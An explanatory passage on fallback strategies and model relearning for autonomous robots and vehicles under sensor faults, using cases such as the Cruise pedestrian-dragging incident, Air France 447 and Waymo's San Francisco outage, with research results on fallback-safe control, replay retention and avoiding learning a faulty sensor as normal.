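The ice column assumes braking at 1 m/s². An agent that can't tell whether it has a bad sensor or is on ice has to plan for ice. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance by more than half in every column, so slowing down is a useful first response to weak evidence. If the cart can see only 30 m of clear track and expects a four-second delay, it should never exceed about 6 m/s, even when all its sensors seem to be working.

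### Keeping a fallback within reach

The same reasoning can guide every decision before a fault occurs. A robot using model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), the robot computes two plans at once. The normal plan pursues the task using the learned perception system. The fallback plan uses only measurements that would still be reliable if that system failed, and it must end in a recovery set, which contains states where the robot can stay safe without the perception system. A drone's recovery set could consist of states where it is on the ground, stationary and away from roads.

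Both plans must begin with the same action, so after taking it the robot can still follow the fallback plan if an alarm comes at the next step. If no such pair of plans exists, the robot has to change what it was going to do.

In one simulation, a drone that used a camera to estimate its position had to cross a road. It slowed as it approached, keeping a landing place on the near side within reach, and crossed only after finding a plan that could reach the far side instead. A second drone planned normally and looked for a fallback only after its camera failed, when it could no longer avoid landing on the road.

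They also simulated an airplane taxiing with a neural network that had learned to estimate its position from 40,000 images of clear mornings. Rain, snow and darkness made the estimates much worse. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires no camera. To set the alarm threshold, they recorded 100 runs and used the detector's scores from the moment the position error first became too large. Because these scores come from failures, the method can limit the share of faults it misses, which calibration on normal data can't do. Limiting that share to 5% takes at least 20 recorded failures.

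In 900 test runs, the detector missed no more faults than promised, and the false alarm rate was close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the airplane never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have failed.

The guarantee holds only if the new conditions resemble those in the recordings and the fallback's own measurements are accurate. The simulation always gave the airplane its true speed. The guarantee would not cover a real airplane whose wheel sensor failed along with its camera.

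### Stopping and pulling over

Stopping is often a good fallback because it requires little information. Pulling over requires more, because the vehicle has to move through space that its faulty perception may have misjudged.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit the pedestrian and then stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and reported in January 2024 that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected that someone was underneath. The car then began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

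The car was in a recovery set when it first stopped. It left that set because of a diagnosis by the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor scrape, since a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. But after a collision the car can't explain, moving needs much stronger evidence than staying put. A person who looked at the camera images first could have supplied that evidence.

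A simulated test in the supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* shows a similar problem: a sound fallback policy can fail if it acts on a bad estimate of the state. When a driving agent met an unfamiliar event, such as a blocked road, and had no special response, it failed every time. When it was ordered to respond, for example by pulling over, it still failed 63% of the time because the strange images had corrupted the internal state it used to carry out the order. When the agent rejected those images, the failure rate fell to 7.7%.

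### Letting a language model choose the fallback

A fixed fallback can't suit every situation. Stopping may be safe for a boat near a diver but not for one beside a burning ship. Some researchers therefore use vision-language models, which can interpret images, to choose the fallback.

The main difficulty is speed. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, describe a system called FORTRESS that does the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, one model looks for possible landing places, such as empty roofs, and another lists dangers, such as fire or people nearby. FORTRESS stores the results. After an alarm, it compares descriptions of the surroundings with the stored dangers and plans a path to a stored landing place. On a real drone, the times were:

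| Task | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing places | In advance | 5.8 s |
| List dangers | In advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Check for dangers | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

The cart would travel 13 m in the 1.3 seconds after the alarm, compared with 58 m if it first had to wait for the landing-place model.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. On descriptions of a building site recorded with a four-legged robot, the best version of the fast check had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, against 0.87 for the best reasoning model prompted directly. But two other versions, which used different models to compare the descriptions, reached only 0.73 and 0.66. FORTRESS also needs working cameras and depth sensors to detect that a stored landing place is no longer clear, so it is better suited to handling dangers in the environment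 than broken sensors.

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested a vision-language model that chooses a short manoeuvre for a boat while a remote operator prepares to take over. Software first removes any path that leaves the water, and the model then picks one of the remaining paths or holds position. In 40 harbour scenes with fires, warning signs, divers' flags or people in the water, human raters found its choice acceptable 68% of the time. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes and always steering to starboard in 50%. With so few scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap.

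The best model in this test, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, took 16 seconds to choose a path. In ten scenes with a fire, the chosen path had, on average, moved the boat slightly closer to the fire after 10 seconds and 3.5 m farther away after a minute. In five trials on the water, a different setting took about 30 seconds, and the researchers triggered the alert by hand. The models described scenes better than they acted on them, like the tool-using agents that detected a bad result and used it anyway.

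Newer models still have trouble with perception and delay. In *DrivingBench* (2026), vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones. They misread the boundary in 8 of 11 attempts. In one attempt, a Fable model sent a steering command 20 seconds after its last camera image, and the turn was far too gentle. A language model is therefore more useful for preparing a fallback than for steering during an emergency.

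### Handing over to a person

People can recognise problems that no engineer listed, but they need time to understand what is happening. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on automated inland vessels in which people could need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple scenarios. Survey results suggest that takeovers on merchant ships need minutes. A cart moving at 10 m/s would cover 200 m in 20 seconds, so it needs another fallback to keep it safe until the person is ready.

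Air France flight 447 shows what can happen without a safe response to an alarm. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

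The computers had detected the fault correctly, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. When the crew took over, the airplane was flying normally, but they had little indication of what was wrong. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to fly at a set pitch and engine thrust, but the crew didn't use it. Pitch and thrust largely determine speed, so the procedure relies on a predicted speed instead of a measured one. An autopilot that held the existing pitch and thrust for a minute could have given the crew time to work out the problem, although holding them for too long in turbulence would also be risky.

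The airplane's stall warning was also misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the airplane was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, as if the correct action had caused the problem. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, but a sudden handover makes safety depend on how well a surprised person copes in the first few seconds.

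A handover can also fail because too many agents need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. Waymo reported three days later that the outage had caused a spike in these requests. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion, and Waymo paused its service.

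Suppose a fleet has 300 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. On average, between one and two workers are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the fleet needs 30 workers. Staffing based on independent faults will be too low when one event affects many cars, just as duplicate sensors don't help when they all freeze together. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests.

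### The cost of needless fallbacks

Each of Waymo's requests was a cautious choice, but together they blocked streets. A needless stop can also cause a collision from behind.

A fallback is worth its cost if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H is the harm the fallback would prevent, and C is what the fallback costs. Suppose the cart has one dangerous fault every 10,000 hours, and its detector raises 36 false alarms an hour. Only one alarm in 360,000 is genuine, so stopping for each one makes sense only if a fault does more than 360,000 times as much harm as a stop. If slowing down costs a fiftieth as much and prevents nearly as much harm, the ratio falls to about 7,200.

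The agent should therefore use more than one threshold. On weak evidence, the cart can slow down and run a test, such as coasting to see whether a slip disappears, and it can stop only when the evidence is stronger. This works only if slowing down leaves enough distance to gather that evidence and then stop. The stopping-distance formula shows whether it does.

Engineers also have to decide when the agent may return to normal operation. If it returns as soon as the residual falls below the alarm threshold, noise can make it switch back and forth, as the Space Shuttle's software did between gyros. A lower threshold for returning, and a minimum time below it, would prevent most of this switching. But a low residual isn't enough if the agent has stopped using the sensor or stopped moving, because many faults don't show when the agent is still. The agent may need to check the sensor against an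 independent reference before returning to normal.

Sinha and colleagues' method avoids this decision by never returning to normal operation during a run. That is acceptable for an airplane waiting on a taxiway for someone to inspect it, but a robot whose surroundings have changed permanently would stay in its fallback until someone updated its model.

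## Relearning the model after a lasting change

A fallback policy can keep a robot safe temporarily, but if the world has changed permanently, the robot needs a new model to work normally again. Suppose the cart's wheels turn at 10 m/s while its reported position advances at only 8 m/s. If the track has a new, slippery coating, the cart should learn that each metre of wheel movement now carries it 0.8 m. But if the satellite receiver is misreporting the position, learning this would make the cart's model wrong.

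An agent should therefore update its model only if the change lasts, its sensors are working, and it can learn without causing harm. Ten seconds on a patch of ice doesn't justify relearning the model. The agent needs the isolation tests described earlier to check its sensors.

### Self-modelling robots and model banks

In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motors, and two sensors that measured how its body tilted. It repeated these steps:

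1. It made a movement and recorded the tilt.
2. It searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way, and kept 15 candidates.
3. It chose the next movement to make the candidates' predictions disagree as much as possible.

After 16 rounds, the robot used the most accurate candidate to plan a gait. When it lost the lower part of a leg, it repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter, and planned a new gait. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) cites this robot as a successful example of recovery through self-modelling. Movements chosen to distinguish between the candidates identified the body more reliably than random ones. But after the damage, the search could change only the sizes of the limbs, and it relied on the tilt sensors. A faulty tilt sensor could have made a healthy leg look damaged.

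Another early approach was to keep a bank of models, one for each set of conditions. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) added a new model whenever none of the existing ones predicted well. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) uses CUSUM to choose between models. It keeps a running total for each stored model of the evidence that the model explains recent steps better than the current one, and another total of the evidence that no stored model fits. When a total passes the threshold, the agent switches to the matching model, or starts a new one if none fits.

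The method was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with wind, faulty joints and new target speeds. When earlier conditions returned, the agent recognised them and reused what it had learned. It didn't create a separate model for wind, because wind barely changed how the robot moved. A new model still needs a warm-up period before the agent can judge its predictions, so the method can't cope with conditions that are always new and change very quickly.

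### Changepoint-Aware World Models

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its model and discards old experience, whereas a model bank sets the old model aside. The agent uses DreamerV3, which stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. After a sudden change, most of the buffer describes the world as it was before.

Yang detects the change by running CUSUM on the model's dynamics loss, which is the surprise measured during training updates. Surprise on fresh steps alone was too weak and noisy. The detector takes one loss value every 100 frames. Because the loss also drifts while the agent is still learning, the detector compares each value with the mean and standard deviation of the previous 100 values, leaving out the most recent few. This moving baseline keeps slow learning from triggering the detector, but it could also hide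 slow wear, and Yang leaves gradual changes to future work.

After an alarm, the agent cuts its buffer from about 150,000 steps to the newest 10,000. New experience replaces the remaining old steps within roughly 10,000 frames. The agent keeps its policy and its encoder, the network that turns observations into the model's internal code.

Yang trained a simulated two-legged walker, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. From the same starting point, one agent kept training on its full buffer, one discarded old experience, and one replaced its dynamics model with a fresh, untrained one. The table shows their average scores:

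| Change | Frames since the change | Full buffer | Fresh model | Old experience discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Doubled gravity | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Halved motors | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Halved motors | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old experience worked much better than keeping it. It also avoided the early losses of starting with a fresh model, although both approaches ended with similar scores. None of the agents came close to the walker's original score of about 900, which may be impossible to reach with half the motor strength.

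For these comparisons, Yang told the agents when the change happened. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the agent relied on its own detector, which detected the change 200 to 1,000 frames after it happened and gave no false alarms before it. The agent then recovered as well as when Yang told it the time of the change.

The evidence comes from one task and three random seeds, all starting from the same trained agent. Discarding old experience also hurt performance after a milder change. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept its full buffer recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded old experience levelled off at about 716.

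### How much old experience to keep

Old data are slightly wrong but plentiful, while new data are right but scarce. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the trade-off with a simple estimate. Suppose an agent has n_o old measurements and n_f fresh ones, each with noise variance σ², and the true value has changed by M. The best weight to give the old average is

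β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

Suppose the cart is estimating how far it moves each second when its wheel sensor reads 10 m/s. It has 1,000 measurements from before the change and 10 from after it, all with independent noise and a standard deviation of 0.71 m. The average of the old measurements should get 83% of the weight in the estimate if the distance has changed by 0.1 m, but about 1% if it has changed by 2 m. Once the cart has 1,000 new measurements, the old average should get only about 5% even if the change is 0.1 m.

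The agent doesn't know M in advance, and earlier conditions may return. Yang and colleagues tested both problems on the same walker with five seeds. One agent kept everything, one kept only the newest 10,000 steps, and one kept a deliberately varied sample of its past:

| Change | Everything | Newest steps | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
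| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Retraining on the varied sample worked well after both changes and didn't require predicting whether the old conditions would return, but it reduced performance somewhat when nothing changed. On a second simulated body, it improved performance less after permanent damage than retraining on the newest steps did, but it reduced performance less when conditions alternated.

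A small difference in the size of a change can determine whether forgetting helps. Keeping only the newest steps lowered the score by 154 when motors were at 60% of their strength, but raised it by 68 at 50%. Yang and colleagues also built a program that decides whether to forget based on how strongly the joints respond to commands. It detected the permanent halving of motor strength one episode later in all five runs, but correctly chose to forget in only three. It made the better choice in 19 of 24 recorded runs.

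### Relearning on real hardware

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses prediction errors to trigger relearning automatically. Its agent, which also uses DreamerV3, predicts observations and rewards for the next 15 steps and later compares them with what happened. If either the observation error or the reward error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the agent resumes training its model and policy, using only experience from after the change.

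The agent also has to decide when to stop. It waits until the reward, the prediction errors and several training losses have all settled, because the policy can appear to have finished learning while the model is still improving. They tested three machines:

| Machine | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | One random joint's gear ratio halved | Mostly recovered within 10,000 steps (2 minutes) |
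| Simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot | One hind leg's motors limited to a third of their speed | Steady walking after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
| Real model car, 1:10 scale | Moved from simulation to a real track | Stable driving after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes) |

The car needed about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, to score as well as it had in simulation. The researchers then put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20%, and the car learned to drive more slowly. Its average observation error hardly changed, even though the error in its predicted rate of turning rose sharply. Averaging over all the readings hid this increase, so an agent should also monitor each reading separately.

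The study doesn't compare the method with an agent that keeps its old experience. One ANYmal run never settled, so the method abandoned it, and the car crashed after moving to the real track. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that this kind of learning requires repeated mistakes, which would often be unacceptable outside a laboratory. They suggest that a damaged inspection robot should learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, whereas a rover on another planet may have to keep trying.

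### Learning a fault as normal

The main danger is relearning the model from a broken or spoofed sensor. Suppose the cart is moving at 10 m/s, but false satellite signals make its reported position fall another 2 m behind every second. If the cart learns that it moves 0.8 m per metre of wheel movement, its predictions match the false positions and the residual disappears. After an hour, its estimated position is wrong by 7.2 km and no alarm has sounded. If the false signals then stop, the genuine ones will trigger the alarm.

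Relearning the model to fit a faulty sensor is worse than missing the fault, because it removes the evidence that could have revealed the fault later. A controller can make a similar mistake without learning. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes how a faulty sensor lets a controller bring the measured error to zero while the true output stays off target.

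None of the relearning tests above included a deliberate sensor fault. Yang justifies keeping the encoder by noting that the changes affect how states evolve but not how observations relate to states. A sensor fault changes that relationship instead, but it could also raise the dynamics loss and trigger the same response. The mistake may not show up in the reward either. Domberg and Schildbach's car earns reward for speed, so a speed reading that was 20% too high would also raise the reward.

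An attacker can exploit relearning. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that gradual false readings can teach a regularly retrained detector to accept an attack it would otherwise have caught. Retraining only on data that raised no alarm doesn't prevent this, because each false reading can stay below the alarm threshold.

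### An independent reference

The strongest safeguard is a measurement that the suspected fault can't affect. The cart's mapped posts are 600 m apart, so at 10 m/s it passes one every minute. If the receiver is being spoofed, it reports only 480 m of travel when the cart reaches the next post. If the track is slippery, the cart takes 75 seconds to reach the post, and the receiver correctly reports 600 m. The post doesn't show whether the wheels are slipping or the wheel sensor reads too high, so the cart still needs a test such as coasting before it updates its braking distance.

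With a good reference, an agent can relearn how to interpret a damaged sensor. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robot wrist that estimates forces from how it bends. Cutting or melting its parts makes those estimates wrong. To correct them, the method combines 30 prepared models of possible damage, weighted to best reproduce readings from a separate force sensor. An object of known weight could also serve as the reference.

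The wrist needed one minute of data and 4.5 seconds of computing to relearn its model after the damage. Before the damage, it kept contact with a curved surface for 85% of the path using only its own force estimates. It failed the task after the damage and reached 85% again after relearning. The method is fast because it adjusts only the weights and leaves the neural networks unchanged.

### A frozen copy and limits on change

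The agent should also keep a frozen copy of its old model so it can undo a bad update and measure how far the new model has moved from the original. If the old model starts to predict well again, the change has probably ended.

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to estimate values that industrial plants can't measure continuously. A small correction on top of the model can represent a sensor offset, a change of scale, or one of three changes in the process. Delayed measurements of the true value guide the correction, which shrinks towards zero when the evidence is weak.

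These limits can make the correction less effective. In tests based on a mineral-processing plant, the limited correction reduced one model's error by 20% on changes that its inputs barely revealed, while the correction without limits reduced it by 77%. But on changes that the inputs did reveal, the limited correction made the error 18% smaller than the frozen model's, while the correction without limits made it 9% larger.

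Another option is to let only one number change. Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, studied 45 ship motors. Maintenance had changed the cooling on several ships, and some motors then ran about 7°C cooler than their models predicted, which could hide overheating. Tveten and Stakkeland left the models unchanged and added an adjustable offset, which they estimated from older readings so that a fault in progress wouldn't become part of the baseline.

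In a test with 1,000 simulated faults, a gradually updated offset cut the number of missed faults from 68 to 30, while false alarms stayed at four. When Tveten and Stakkeland reversed the change so that the motors ran hotter, the offset cut false alarms from 189 to 4 but raised missed faults from 58 to 95. The method relies on overheating lasting hours and harmless changes lasting more than a day, so the offset could adjust to a sensor that fails over several months and hide the fault. Tveten and Stakkeland also suggest limiting the offset.

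Like the cap on the moving baseline, such a limit should apply to the total change, because 1% an hour adds up to 20% in 20 hours. A limit of 3% from the frozen copy would allow for tyre wear, but it would also stop the cart from learning about the slippery coating by itself. For a change that large, the cart should stay in its fallback until the posts or a person confirm what has happened.
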